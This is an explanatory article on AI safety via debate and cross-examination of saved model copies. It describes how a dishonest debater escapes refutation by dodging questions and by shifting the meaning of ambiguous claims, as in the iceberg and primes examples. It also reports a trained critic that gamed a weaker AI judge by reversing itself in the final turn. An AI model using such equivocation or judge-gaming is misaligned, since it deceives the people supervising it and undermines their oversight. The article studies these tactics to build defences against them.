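# Holding AI debaters to their earlier claims through cross-examination

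## Debate between AI systems and the idea of being committed to a claim

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check. Two copies of a model argue about a question in front of a weaker judge, usually a person, and the copy that convinces the judge earns a reward. The hope is that truthful debaters will tend to win, because each side gains by exposing the other's falsehoods. But nobody can refute a debater that keeps changing what it claimed. Cross-examination is a way to hold a debater to its earlier words by having saved copies of it answer questions about what it meant.

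Developers shape a model's behaviour partly by having people rate it, but ratings help little if the rater cannot tell good work from bad. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, sort tasks by how hard they are to supervise. A person can demonstrate some tasks for the model to imitate. For others, a person can only recognise success. You may have no idea how to move a robot's joints to produce a backflip, for example, but you can see whether it did one. In the hardest tasks, a person cannot judge even the result, because its flaws are too subtle to spot unaided. OpenAI's announcement of the paper, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), gives the example of an agent coordinating a large set of industrial robots. Irving and colleagues propose having another AI system point out the flaws. That criticism may also be flawed, so the system being criticised can reply,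 and so on.

### The debate game

In the basic game, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "favour whoever said the most useful true thing". One debater's gain is the other's loss by design. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty, but they had no prior definition of honesty to reward, and two debaters with a shared interest could agree on a consistent set of lies. The same trained model can play both sides, which keeps the debaters evenly matched.

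In their example, someone asks where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, answers "Alaska", and the other, Bob, answers "Bali". Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob counters that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge now has to assess only a fact about passport processing, instead of a comparison of two destinations that could have gone on for pages. The exchange stops when a debater sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels sure. In this example, a judge might have felt sure after "Bali", and then sure of the opposite after the remark about the passport.

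In this exchange about whether to visit Alaska or Bali, neither debater mentions Bali's beaches or Alaska's pleasant summer. The full case for either destination is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and the debate follows one path through it. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go, where an amateur can watch two professionals and see who won without being able to evaluate any of the moves. One path is evidence about the whole tree only if both debaters are strong enough to choose the path that matters.

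The example also includes a rule that a debater who switches arguments concedes. If Alice had responded to Bali with "Wait, no… Hawaii!", she would have lost, since Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. Another of Irving and colleagues' examples, about counting primes, shows the reason for this strictness more clearly. Alice states how many primes there are up to some very large number, and how many up to half of it. If her total is false, her count for at least one of the two halves must be false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob chooses again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. Later work on debate calls this round-by-round narrowing recursion. It exposes a false total only because Alice's earlier counts stay fixed. If she could revise them as she went, she could make each piece look right when it was examined.

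Debate depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question. Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, where one model argues to the judge with no opponent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments, judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. With human consultants, judges made many of their errors because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

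That comparison is a little unfair to consultancy, since a model told to defend an answer it would not endorse is bound to mislead. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, avoided this problem by having the consultant work out its own answer to a programming or logic problem and argue for it. Their debates added a critic that was free to agree or disagree. The critic raised the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models, and made no difference in the other two. It helped where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that having an opponent helps, but very weak evidence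 about long exchanges, where a debater can go back on earlier claims.

The choice of judge also matters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from about 85% to 79%, though the drop was just short of statistical significance.

### Training a model and checking an answer

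People can use debate to train a model or to check a particular answer, and the two uses are easy to confuse. In training, the judge's verdict becomes a reward, and thousands of these rewards shape the model. Irving and colleagues point out that once this training has worked, the user can take the opening answer without holding the debate. OpenAI likewise described debate as "a way to get a training signal".

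Beth Barnes, who had tested debate rules on human players at OpenAI, told Filan (2021) in an interview for his podcast on AI safety that a single transcript gives a reader no particular reason to trust the winner. Winning is evidence only if the loser raised the available criticisms, and training is supposed to produce opponents who do.

Checking is closer to what most users need. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* considers a person who has one model's answer and must decide whether to accept it. Solving that problem would not solve the problem of training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) distinguishes checking that a model computes the right function from getting a model to learn it, and argues that the theory of debate has neglected learning. Practical safety arguments also depend on learning. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau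 and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a system is safe because debate trained it to be honest. Elasky and colleagues note that this argument needs a trustworthy reward from debate and several further assumptions, including that training converges and that debaters cannot win with obfuscated arguments (long, flawed arguments in which neither side can find the flaw).

When debate is used to check a single answer, a debater contradicting its earlier claims is only a reason to distrust that answer. When debate is used in training, a contradiction that the judge notices lowers the reward, so the model should learn to contradict itself less often. If the judge misses the contradiction, training rewards it, much as a judge who passes wrong answers teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable.

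### Copying and rewinding a model

Someone who wants to know what a language model meant by an earlier statement can question the version of the model from before it had information about which interpretation would help it. This is impossible with a person. If she is asked what she meant by something she said an hour ago, she will answer with everything since then in mind, including anything she has learned about which interpretation would help her.

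A model's reply depends on its weights, the text before it and random sampling. As Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) explain in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, the model takes a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) w₁ … wₙ and computes a probability P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ) for every possible next token. The system draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. The core model keeps no internal state between calls (*Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, 2026), so the text must include anything it needs from earlier.

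An operator can restore a debater to its state at round two by giving the same weights only the transcript up to that point. The copy isn't pretending to forget round three, because its transcript ends before that round. *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025) presents software that lets programmers save a conversation at a checkpoint and branch off from it, much as they do with code. Barnes told Filan that the ability to question a saved copy was one of the things that made debate look more promising to her, and that nobody can yet do the same with a human.

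The restoration requires the same model. As a model reads, it builds internal representations of the conversation, and *Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains that these are meaningful only relative to the weights that produced them. A different model given the same transcript builds its own representations. The weights also keep changing during training, so an operator who replays an old transcript through a later version of the model is questioning a somewhat different debater. The operator must also save any private notes or hidden reasoning that the debater was working from.

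Sampling is a further complication because the same copy can answer the same question differently on two occasions. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercially served models still vary with the randomness set to zero, which should make their answers repeatable. One answer from one copy is therefore a sample from a range of likely replies.

A harder worry is that an earlier claim may have had no settled meaning to recover. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot without hidden notes gives answers that fit its previous ones and names an object only at the end. If that last reply is regenerated, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well.

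Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, tested whether a model hosting a game of Hangman stays committed to one secret word. Partway through the game, they fork the conversation. In one branch they ask for the secret word, and in each of the others they ask whether it is a particular candidate that fits the letters so far. A consistent host confirms the word it revealed in the first branch and rejects the rest. Chat models that saw only the public conversation failed whatever their size, while adding a private working memory restored consistency. Baldelli and colleagues also prove that models without such a memory must fail. If the conversation so far fits two different words, the model sees identical text whichever of them is the secret, so its replies cannot depend on which one it is.

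The proof works only if the secret varies from game to game while the model and the text stay the same. A model whose weights always led it to the same word after the same opening would pass without any memory. This is the case that matters for a debater, which needs no hidden record of what it meant by "expedited", provided that the weights and the text up to that point lead every copy to explain the word in the same way.

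### Commitment, belief and enforced consistency

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* defines asserting something as claiming that it is the case. Philosophers disagree about what asserting consists in, but one influential view ties it to commitment. Marsili (2024) divides this commitment into two parts in *The definition of assertion*. The speaker becomes open to criticism if the claim turns out false, and takes on a responsibility to defend it against a legitimate challenge or else take it back. Someone who says "Luca kissed Mara" can't shrug off the question "Is that true?", as they could if they had said "I guess that Luca kissed Mara". Marsili adds that a speaker who asserts something should not later contradict it, though he sees no need to include this in the definition. Here, assertoric commitment means the responsibility a speaker takes on, by asserting something,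 to defend it, accept what follows from it, or withdraw it.

A speaker can be fully committed to a claim without believing it, as a liar is. AI debaters, too, can argue for what they appear not to believe. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) describes an experiment that first established what models believed about a question, then told them about a judge likely to hold the opposite view and let them choose which side to defend. The models were more persuasive when they argued in line with their beliefs, but a judge who sees only the argument cannot be sure whether they did.

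Enforced consistency is weaker than assertoric commitment. It means only that someone detects and penalises a debater's contradictions of its earlier claims, whatever the debater believes or undertakes. If Bob invents the two-week passport service and every copy of him repeats the invention, he satisfies enforced consistency while saying something false. Alice, meanwhile, may lose under the rule that defeated "Hawaii" if she notices an honest mistake in her own argument and withdraws it, even though the ordinary standards of assertion require her to do so.

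Even so, requiring consistency alone can help an honest debater considerably. Irving and colleagues tested a version of debate that used pictures of handwritten digits instead of language. The judge was an image classifier that recognised a digit 59.4% of the time from six randomly chosen pixels. Two debating programs saw the whole picture and took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other trying to make the judge get it wrong. When the liar could leave open which wrong digit it was arguing for, the honest program won 74.4% of the games. When the liar had to name its digit at the start, the honest program won 88.9%. With four pixels instead of six, this requirement raised the honest program's win rate from 59.7% to 85.2%. In both versions the liar won if the judge scored a wrong digit above the true one, so the gain came from making the liar choose that digit in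 advance. The liar had no beliefs about digits and no duty to defend its choice, but it could not switch to another digit.

Holding the liar to its word was easy there because it could name only ten digits and the software recorded its choice. A debater that argues in sentences also states its claim at the outset, but a sentence is more open to interpretation than a digit. What is needed, then, to hold a model to what it said?

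## How a debater escapes refutation by shifting its meaning

In late 2019 a team at OpenAI looked for rules of debate that would let an honest debater beat a dishonest one, with people standing in for the AI systems. The debaters knew a good deal of physics and the judges knew little, to imitate the gap between a capable model and the person supervising it. One debater truthfully defended the right answer to a physics question, while the other defended a clearly worse answer and could say anything. The dishonest debater often escaped criticism by dodging it. When the team tightened the rules to prevent this, the dishonest debater often escaped by changing what its earlier words meant.

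### The 2019 trials

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a firm grasp of concepts but little calculation (*Writeup*). One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts (it stays the same). They wanted questions that attentive judges often got wrong, that debaters reliably got right, and that no single insight would settle. A question about slinkies turned out badly because nobody on the team could find a convincing explanation for the behavior shown in videos.

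At first, the debaters took turns writing free text, up to 350 characters at a time. The team planned to have many workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, judge the transcripts. It would then compare their accuracy after reading a debate with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation, which might be right or wrong. The workers rushed, so the team switched to smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when these judges spent about an hour on each debate.

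The team then dropped the comparisons and aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. From then on, it mostly played the game internally, worked out why a debate had gone wrong, changed the rules and played again.

This was iterative design work with no controlled measurement of success, and Barnes told Filan that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for it. The trials can't show how often dishonest debaters win or how much any rule change helped. They are better evidence that a particular trick exists and can fool intelligent people, since a few clear cases are enough to establish that. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, treats the trick as a known flaw in debate but lists the benefit of cross-examination as something researchers still need to replicate with people.

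### Dodging the question

Debate works only if the honest debater can show the judge the flaw in the other side's argument and make the result depend on it. This often failed when debaters argued in free text. In one debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" density meant, then asked a new question. According to Barnes and colleagues, the dishonest debater was faking confusion to delay and avoid answering.

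Dishonest debaters also ignored questions, or complained that they were too vague to answer. Barnes told Filan that a debater might pretend a criticism was about something else, or respond by claiming that the critic's own argument was flawed. Judges lost track of which objections a debater had dealt with, and the two sides often ended up repeating the most persuasive parts of their cases.

A dishonest debater could also mislead the judge without dodging anything, by breaking the problem down in the wrong way and then making only true statements within that breakdown. The honest debater seemed to do worse when they spent the debate attacking this breakdown instead of presenting a better one.

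More careful judges would not have solved the problem. When two physicists each say the other has made a mistake, a layperson cannot tell which accusation to pursue, however closely she reads. Barnes pointed out that the physicists do know, so good rules would use the debaters' knowledge to decide where the judge looks.

### Why stricter rules exposed the ambiguity

The team tried formal styles of argument, advance commitments and several kinds of recursion. Under the later rules, both debaters wrote an argument at the same time, with two to four claims in no more than 250 characters. They then objected to parts of each other's arguments, and one disputed objection became the subject of the next round. The judge decided the whole debate on the last and narrowest round. Each side had to present its own case and defend it against a specific objection, which made it harder to change the subject.

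A debater who has to defend a particular sentence can still choose what the sentence means. In free text, ambiguity was one of many ways to escape refutation, and the new rules blocked several of the others. Recursion also created ambiguity, because taking a claim out of an argument removes the context that would show what the debater meant. A judge who concentrates on one round may not notice that a word meant something different in another.

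Even in the prime-counting game, a debater can keep her numbers fixed and change what her words mean, as Barnes and colleagues show with an example. The dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She splits her total into three primes up to 5 and two primes "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, both counts are correct, but she has counted 5 twice and the total doesn't follow. If "between" excludes 5, the total follows, but the count of two is false because the only prime left is 7. Without cross-examination, she can wait to hear the objection and then choose the meaning that avoids it.

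Making debaters commit to everything in advance did not look feasible either. Barnes considered having each debater write down every claim it might need and then refer only to those, but an opponent could take the argument in far too many directions and would deliberately ask for something that wasn't on the list.

### One claim with two readings

In its general form, the trick begins with a dishonest debater who wants to establish Y, and argues:

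1. X is true.
2. If X is true, then Y is true.

Suppose a debater argues that X is true (step 1) and that Y follows from X (step 2). This establishes Y as long as X means the same thing in both steps. But suppose X has two reasonable readings, where X₁ is true but does not support Y, and X₂ would support Y but is false. The debater can then claim to have meant X₁ when the opponent challenges step 1, and X₂ when the opponent challenges step 2. Each defence works by itself, but neither reading makes both steps true.

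Barnes and colleagues encountered this in a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside it, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. Here X is "the displacement of the iceberg increases" and Y is "the water spills over". "The iceberg" is ambiguous because it can mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air inside it.

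Suppose an iceberg with an air bubble inside weighs 900 grams, ignoring the tiny weight of the air. A floating object displaces its own weight in water, so the iceberg displaces 900 cubic centimetres. At first, the bubble accounts for 100 of those and the ice for 800. When the air escapes and water fills the hole, the iceberg sinks until the ice alone displaces 900. The ice's displacement has gone up by 100, but the total displacement and the water level have not changed.

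| | "The iceberg" means the ice alone | "The iceberg" means the ice and the air |
|---|---|---|
| Does its displacement increase? | Yes, from 800 to 900 | No, it is 900 before and after |
| Would such an increase make a full tub spill over? | Not by itself, because the ice may only be taking the place of the air | Yes, because the total would rise |
| When does the dishonest debater use this meaning? | When the opponent denies that the displacement increases | When the opponent denies that the water spills over |

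"The iceberg" is only one of the ambiguous terms here. "Displacement" might mean the volume of ice below the waterline, or the larger volume of water that the weight of the ice pushes aside. It might also include the air the iceberg pushes aside above the water. "Weight" could mean mass times gravity or the net downward force, which is slightly less because the surrounding air buoys the iceberg up. Any of these ambiguities could determine whether a statement about the iceberg is correct.

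Barnes and colleagues compare the pattern to the motte-and-bailey fallacy. In *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, Shackel named the fallacy after a type of medieval castle. He explains on the blog Practical Ethics that the bailey, which is desirable land but hard to defend, represents the claim a person would like to make. The motte, which is easy to defend but which nobody particularly wants, represents the safer claim the person retreats to under pressure. Once the critics give up, the person can return to the original claim.

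Shackel thinks that diagnosing a doctrine this way is always fatal to it, because people who know the doctrine can then see its defenders going back and forth. A debate judge is in a worse position because she doesn't know the subject and recursion follows only one path through the argument. If the opponent challenges step 1, the debater never has to defend step 2, so the judge never hears the debater claim to have meant X₂. This also makes the trick harder to catch than ordinary equivocation, which *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026) defines as using an ambiguous word or phrase in more than one sense within the same argument. A careful reader of a finished argument can compare the two senses, but the debater in the iceberg example doesn't have to settle on a sense until the opponent challenges a step.

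### Why the obvious remedies fail

Judges could perhaps learn to notice the trick for themselves. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled study of a related weakness, in which 369 people each read one AI-written debate about a detective story and chose between two suspects. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon or fallacious reasoning. The manipulative style moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, and only 30% of judges could afterwards identify which side had used it. Those who could were less likely to have chosen that side than those who couldn't (48% against 63%).

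The seven fallacies in the study did not include equivocation, and Liu and colleagues kept only manipulations that had already swayed at least one AI judge. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so no opponent responded to the manipulation. The result is good evidence that judges miss these manipulations when nobody points them out, but it does not show how much an honest debater's objection would help.

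AI judges can miss even an open reversal. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, a July 2026 report on training models through debate, describes a critic that learned to agree that a maths solution appeared correct and then call it incorrect in the debate's final turn, when its opponent could no longer point out the reversal. The judge, a smaller model, rejected more correct solutions as training went on.

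Making any ambiguous debater lose would punish the honest one too. Few people could explain an unfamiliar physical concept precisely to a layperson in 250 characters, so both sides inevitably use phrases with several readings. *Debate update*, a later report by Barnes and Christiano mainly about obfuscated arguments, describes how the team dealt with ambiguity in the physics questions themselves by appointing a person who hadn't seen the debate to rule on what a question meant. But an outsider can't rule on a debater's claim in the same way, because the dispute is about what that debater had in mind.

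The honest debater could try explaining the trick to the judge. In the iceberg debate, it could point out that the other side originally needed the total displacement to increase, but is now defending only an increase in the displacement of the ice. The explanation that Barnes and colleagues suggest takes about 220 characters, nearly the whole allowance for objections in a round. The judge also has to remember how the earlier argument used the phrase. Explaining the trick didn't work reliably in practice, even though volume and displacement are fairly easy ideas. The team expected it to be much harder with unfamiliar concepts.

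The honest debater could instead ask the dishonest one what it meant. With only two readings this can work, provided that the honest debater asks before choosing which step to challenge and the judge has time to read the answer. Once the challenge is clear, the dishonest debater can fit its answer to it. It can say it meant the ice alone if the dispute is about whether the displacement increases, and the whole iceberg if it is about whether the water spills over.

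A short answer may also have several meanings. Barnes and colleagues give the example of a long computation whose state at any moment is too large for the judge to read. The dishonest debater briefly describes the state at the start, middle and end. No correct computation leads from that start to that end, so at least one half must contain an error, and the honest debater has to say which. But the description of the middle is vague. Some of the exact states that fit it could follow from the start, others could lead to the end, and none could do both. There may be exponentially many of each, so no practical number of questions will show which half to challenge while the debater can keep adjusting its answers. Asking for clarification fails because the debater already knows which meaning it needs, so Barnes and colleagues proposed questioning a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know this.

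## How cross-examination of saved copies works

Cross-examination depends on a definition of meaning that Barnes explained to Filan. A debater's statement means whatever the debater would have said it meant if asked right after writing it, before it knew how the debate would go. Nobody can check what the debater privately had in mind, but an operator can restore a copy saved at that moment and ask it. Even if the copy lies about its intentions, its answer settles the meaning, and it has to answer without knowing which meaning will help.

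Barnes credited the idea mostly to others. After she gave up on having debaters write down every claim in advance, Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory (the study of how hard problems are to compute). Voss suggested putting the question to a version of the debater that lacked the later knowledge. The opponent can then ask for any commitment when it needs one, so the debater doesn't have to list them all beforehand.

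### The rule and its place in a round

The 2020 rules combine cross-examination with rounds of simultaneous arguments and objections. An objection can target either a single claim or the way the claims fit together. For each objection to its own argument, a debater either concedes, which makes the objection part of its argument, or challenges, which stakes the debate on the objection being wrong. The debate continues for a fixed number of rounds or until no challenged objections are left.

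A debater can cross-examine at any point instead of making an argument. Barnes and colleagues set out the procedure as follows:

1. The questioner picks an earlier claim, objection or cross-examination answer.
2. The operator makes a copy of the debater who wrote it, as that debater was just after writing it.
3. The questioner asks the copy a question of at most 200 characters.
4. The copy answers in at most 200 characters.
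5. The questioner can repeat the question a moderate number of times, perhaps ten, with a new copy each time.
6. The questioner chooses one exchange to show the judge. It takes the place of an argument in the transcript, with a label saying which debater answered.

Each copy must also answer without seeing the later debate or the other copies' answers. Because both debaters write their arguments simultaneously, a copy saved just after writing its argument hasn't seen the opponent's argument from that round either.

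The questioning happens outside the main debate, so a debater can ask ten questions and show the judge only one answer. Ordinary requests for clarification failed because the judge had too little time to read the answers, and this helps with that problem. The questioner can also follow up on a vague answer, since the copy that gave it retains the exchange but still has no information about what happened later in the main debate. A drawback of choosing one answer out of ten is that a questioner can pick out an honest debater's one careless reply.

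*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a 2026 post by a former competitive debater, describes cross-examination in American policy debate. An opponent questions each speaker for three minutes right after a main speech, so the speaker has to answer before hearing the other side's next speech, much as a saved copy does. But the questioner has to think of every useful question on the spot, whereas a debater with access to saved copies can wait until round five to ask about a word from round two, once it is clear why the word matters.

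Other descriptions of cross-examination differ in the details. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), one debater questions a copy of the other from two moves earlier, and the judge can see the answers. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) also lets the judge question copies of either debater. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), the "cross-examiner" is a debater who either accepts each claim the other makes or stops the debate to dispute it.

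### Why either kind of answer hurts a dishonest debater

Suppose again that a dishonest debater needs one meaning of X to show that X is true and another to show that X implies Y. Before objecting, the honest debater asks a saved copy of the dishonest debater what it meant by X. If the copies always give the same answer, at least one of the two steps is false under that meaning, and the honest debater objects to that step. If the copies disagree, the honest debater can show the judge an answer that contradicts what the dishonest debater is now saying.

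The dishonest debater can therefore no longer choose a meaning after seeing the objection. The question does give the copy some information. A copy asked whether "the iceberg" includes the air inside it can tell that somebody cares about the air. But it can't tell which step the honest debater will attack, which it needs to know to choose the safer answer.

This works only if the honest debater can steer the debate to the false step. Barnes and colleagues hadn't settled who should choose among the challenged objections, so as a precaution they let the dishonest debater do it. That debater could then avoid the exposed step by choosing one of its own objections to the honest argument. The honest debater would have to win the dispute over that objection, and it should be able to if its argument is sound and the judge can follow it.

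In their later report, Barnes and Christiano made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose where the debate goes next. If only one debater is willing, it chooses. If both are, one is chosen at random, and if neither is, the debate ends. An honest debater that has learned from cross-examination where the flaw is gains more points by exposing it than it gave up, while a dishonest debater that gives up points to search a sound argument for flaws keeps losing them.

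The honest debater also has to know what to ask. Barnes and colleagues assume it does because both debaters are copies of the same model, so each knows everything the other knows, including how the other would answer a question. A commenter on their write-up doubted this, arguing that two copies of a person racing to solve different puzzles would each concentrate on their own and know little about the other's. Someone replied that the debaters would share activations (the model's internal calculations) as well as weights, like consulting one model twice, but was quite uncertain about this kind of detail. The honest debater needs to know less if it asks its questions before making objections, because it can then read the answer instead of predicting it. It still has to notice which word is ambiguous.

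This shared knowledge creates another difficulty. A dishonest debater does best if all its copies give the same answer and its opponent, which is also a copy, can't predict that answer. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of each other and teammates lose unless they make the same move. If teammates can't coordinate in secret, the other team can work out any move they can agree on. Barnes and colleagues suspected that a game like this has no equilibrium (a set of strategies that no player would gain by changing), so training models on it might produce strange or unstable behaviour.

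### Five primes up to 10

The prime-counting example shows how one answer can decide a debate. In Barnes and colleagues' version, the debate begins with the claim that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. By the second round, it has narrowed to the claim that there are five primes up to 10, which the dishonest debater again splits in two. Suppose she now uses "between" for both ranges, claiming three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10.

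Neither 0 nor 10 is prime, so the only thing that matters is where she puts 5. There are four ways to read "between", depending on which ends of a range it includes:

| What "between" includes | Primes between 0 and 5 | Primes between 5 and 10 | The flaw in her argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ends | 2, 3 and 5 | 5 and 7 | Both counts are right, but she has counted 5 twice, so the total doesn't follow |
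| Only the upper end | 2, 3 and 5 | 7 | There is one prime in the upper range, not two |
| Only the lower end | 2 and 3 | 5 and 7 | There are two primes in the lower range, not three |
| Neither end | 2 and 3 | 7 | Both counts are wrong, and 5 is in neither range |

Each reading of "between 5 and 10" leaves a flaw, but in a different place. The honest debater asks a copy what the phrase means and tells it to answer with the signs for less than, greater than and equal to. If the debater had instead asked "Does 'between' include the ends?", the copy could have said "yes" without specifying whether it meant one end or both.

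In the write-up, the copy answers that the phrase means greater than 5 and at most 10. This makes the second count false, so the honest debater objects that there is only one prime between 5 and 10. If the dishonest debater concedes, her own argument now gives three primes plus one, for a total of four. If she challenges the objection, the next round is about that objection. She can't defend her count by listing 5 and 7, because the honest debater can show the judge the copy's answer. The judge only has to check the numbers from 6 to 10.

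If the copy had included 5 in both ranges, the honest debater would have accepted the two counts and objected to adding them. If some copies had included 5 and others had left it out, he could have attacked either the counts or their addition. When she listed 5 and 7 to defend her count, he would have shown the judge a copy that left 5 out. When she said that her ranges didn't overlap, he would have shown one that put 5 in both.

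This is a very easy case, because the judge could have counted the primes herself and one question can distinguish the four readings. Barnes and colleagues hoped that cross-examination would also work for ambiguities that no single question can resolve, but called their argument for this "hand-wavy". They reasoned that a debater who may be questioned about any part of its argument has to work out the whole argument at the start. It will then either stick to that argument, including the flaw, or contradict itself somewhere. This is plausible, but finding the contradiction could take far more than ten questions.

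### Refusals and non-committal answers

A copy may also refuse to answer, or say that none of the options in the question is right. In the iceberg debate, Barnes and colleagues hoped the honest debater could then rephrase the question to address the complaint. If the copy kept evading, the honest debater could quote its replies to show that it was being unhelpful.

They also have a stronger reply, which doesn't require the judge to decide whether the copy is being evasive. Suppose the honest debater asks whether claim C is true, and the copy says that C is badly framed and is neither true nor false. The dishonest debater should then be unable to use C, or any argument that depends on it, later in the debate, because the honest debater can show the judge that the copy wouldn't affirm C.

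In the prime example, a copy might say that it makes no sense to ask whether 5 is between 5 and 10. The dishonest debater then can't defend her count of two, because 7 is the only other prime in that range. She also can't say that her ranges don't overlap, since that would require 5 to be outside the upper one. Her total of five primes depends on both points, so the copy's refusal to answer leaves her with no argument for it.

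This reply works best when the argument clearly depends on the claim the copy wouldn't affirm. In a debate about physics, the dishonest debater could refuse to affirm C and then rely on a slightly different claim that supports the same conclusion. The honest debater would have to question another copy about the new claim, and the judge would have to see how the two claims were related. Barnes and colleagues accepted that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat cross-examination.

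A question can also be badly framed. Another commenter gave the example "Are viruses alive?", which has no clear answer because "alive" is vague. An honest debater should refuse to give a plain yes or no, and under this rule refusing does it little harm, because it loses only the use of a claim it had no reason to make.

Debaters can also ask each other the same kind of question about a series of claims before the main argument begins, and the judge can treat any claims they both affirm as settled. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes only this kind of cross-examination. A debater erases the opponent's memory of the debate so far, asks it to commit to whether a proposition is true or false, and brings the answer back to the main debate.

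### What to save with the model

Asking whether a proposition is true is different from asking what a debater meant by an earlier statement. A copy of the model with no memory of the debate can answer a question about truth, and that answer, given when nothing is at stake, commits the debater. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* points out that such a copy is easy to make, because the operator just removes the earlier messages from the model's context. But a copy with no memory of saying "between 5 and 10" can only explain what the phrase usually means. To find out what the debater meant, the operator has to restore at least part of its earlier state, which may include private reasoning as well as the visible text of the debate.

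If the operator saves only the visible text, the copy reads its earlier statement much as another copy of the model would. Its answer binds the debater to the public meaning of its words, as that model understands them. The copy can't see the debater's private reasoning, so a secret plan has no effect on the answer. The opponent can also predict the answers well, since it is the same model and can read the same text. However, an honest debater may have reasoned privately about the ice alone and then written "the iceberg", and its copy may say that the phrase includes the air. The debater then has to defend something it never meant, though it could have avoided the problem by writing more precisely.

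If the operator saves both the text and the private reasoning, the copy is held to what the debater planned to mean. This fits Barnes's definition best, since a debater questioned right after writing a statement would still have its notes. It should also make honest debaters more consistent, as a private memory did for models that hosted games of Hangman. The saved reasoning has to stop at the same point as the text, or the copy will learn about later rounds from its own notes.

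A dishonest debater can use private notes too. One commenter imagined a guessing game in which a player changes the secret word whenever the guesser gets close. Suppose a partner who has seen only the player's early notes may have to name the word. The player then does best to write one down and stick to it. But the notes could instead tell the partner that there is no word and to pretend there is. The partner would then answer "yes" if asked whether the notes contained a word, but would have much more trouble saying what it was, because he and the player would have to invent the same word separately. A debater questioning a copy that has private notes should therefore ask what it meant by a phrase, rather than whether it had a definite meaning in mind.

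There seems to be little reason to save the debater's private reasoning without its visible text. Doing so would hold the debater to its plan, regardless of what it wrote. The copy would have the plan but not the sentence the judge read, so it couldn't explain how the two fit together.

Private reasoning also makes the copy's answers harder for the opponent to predict. In a version that Barnes and colleagues designed for people, both debaters can read the notes but the judge can't. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* goes further, proposing that debaters use transparency tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to inspect each other as they were at any earlier point. A debater could then look for signs of what its opponent had meant without relying on the opponent's answer. These choices matter more for current reasoning models than for the models of 2020,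 because current ones do much of their work in private text before they answer. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* recommends revisiting Barnes's work with such models.

### Substitutes for human debaters

Barnes and colleagues reported that cross-examination seemed to help in practice. Their debaters were people, who can't be saved and restored, so the researchers designed two substitutes. Both depend on assumptions that aren't needed when the debaters are models.

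One alternative to using saved copies is backtracking in good faith. Suppose Alice asks Bob what he meant by something he said in round two. His answer surprises her, and she suspects he has changed it to suit what has happened since. They go back to round two, Bob confirms how he will answer the question, and they replay the debate from there. Unlike a saved copy, Bob knows how the debate went when he chooses his answer, but Alice can now change her own moves in response. If they reach the end without going back again, each could predict every answer they wanted to use. Barnes and colleagues consider this equivalent to committing to those answers in advance.

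A losing debater could keep going back to stop the debate from ending, so both debaters have to cooperate. Barnes and Christiano later asked debaters to tell each other as much as possible beforehand about how they would answer, to reduce the number of replays. Barnes and colleagues thought it fair to assume good faith here, because they were imitating a mechanism that was supposed to work on models even without good faith. The human debates can therefore test whether fixed answers help an honest debater, but not whether isolation would force a determined liar to give fixed answers.

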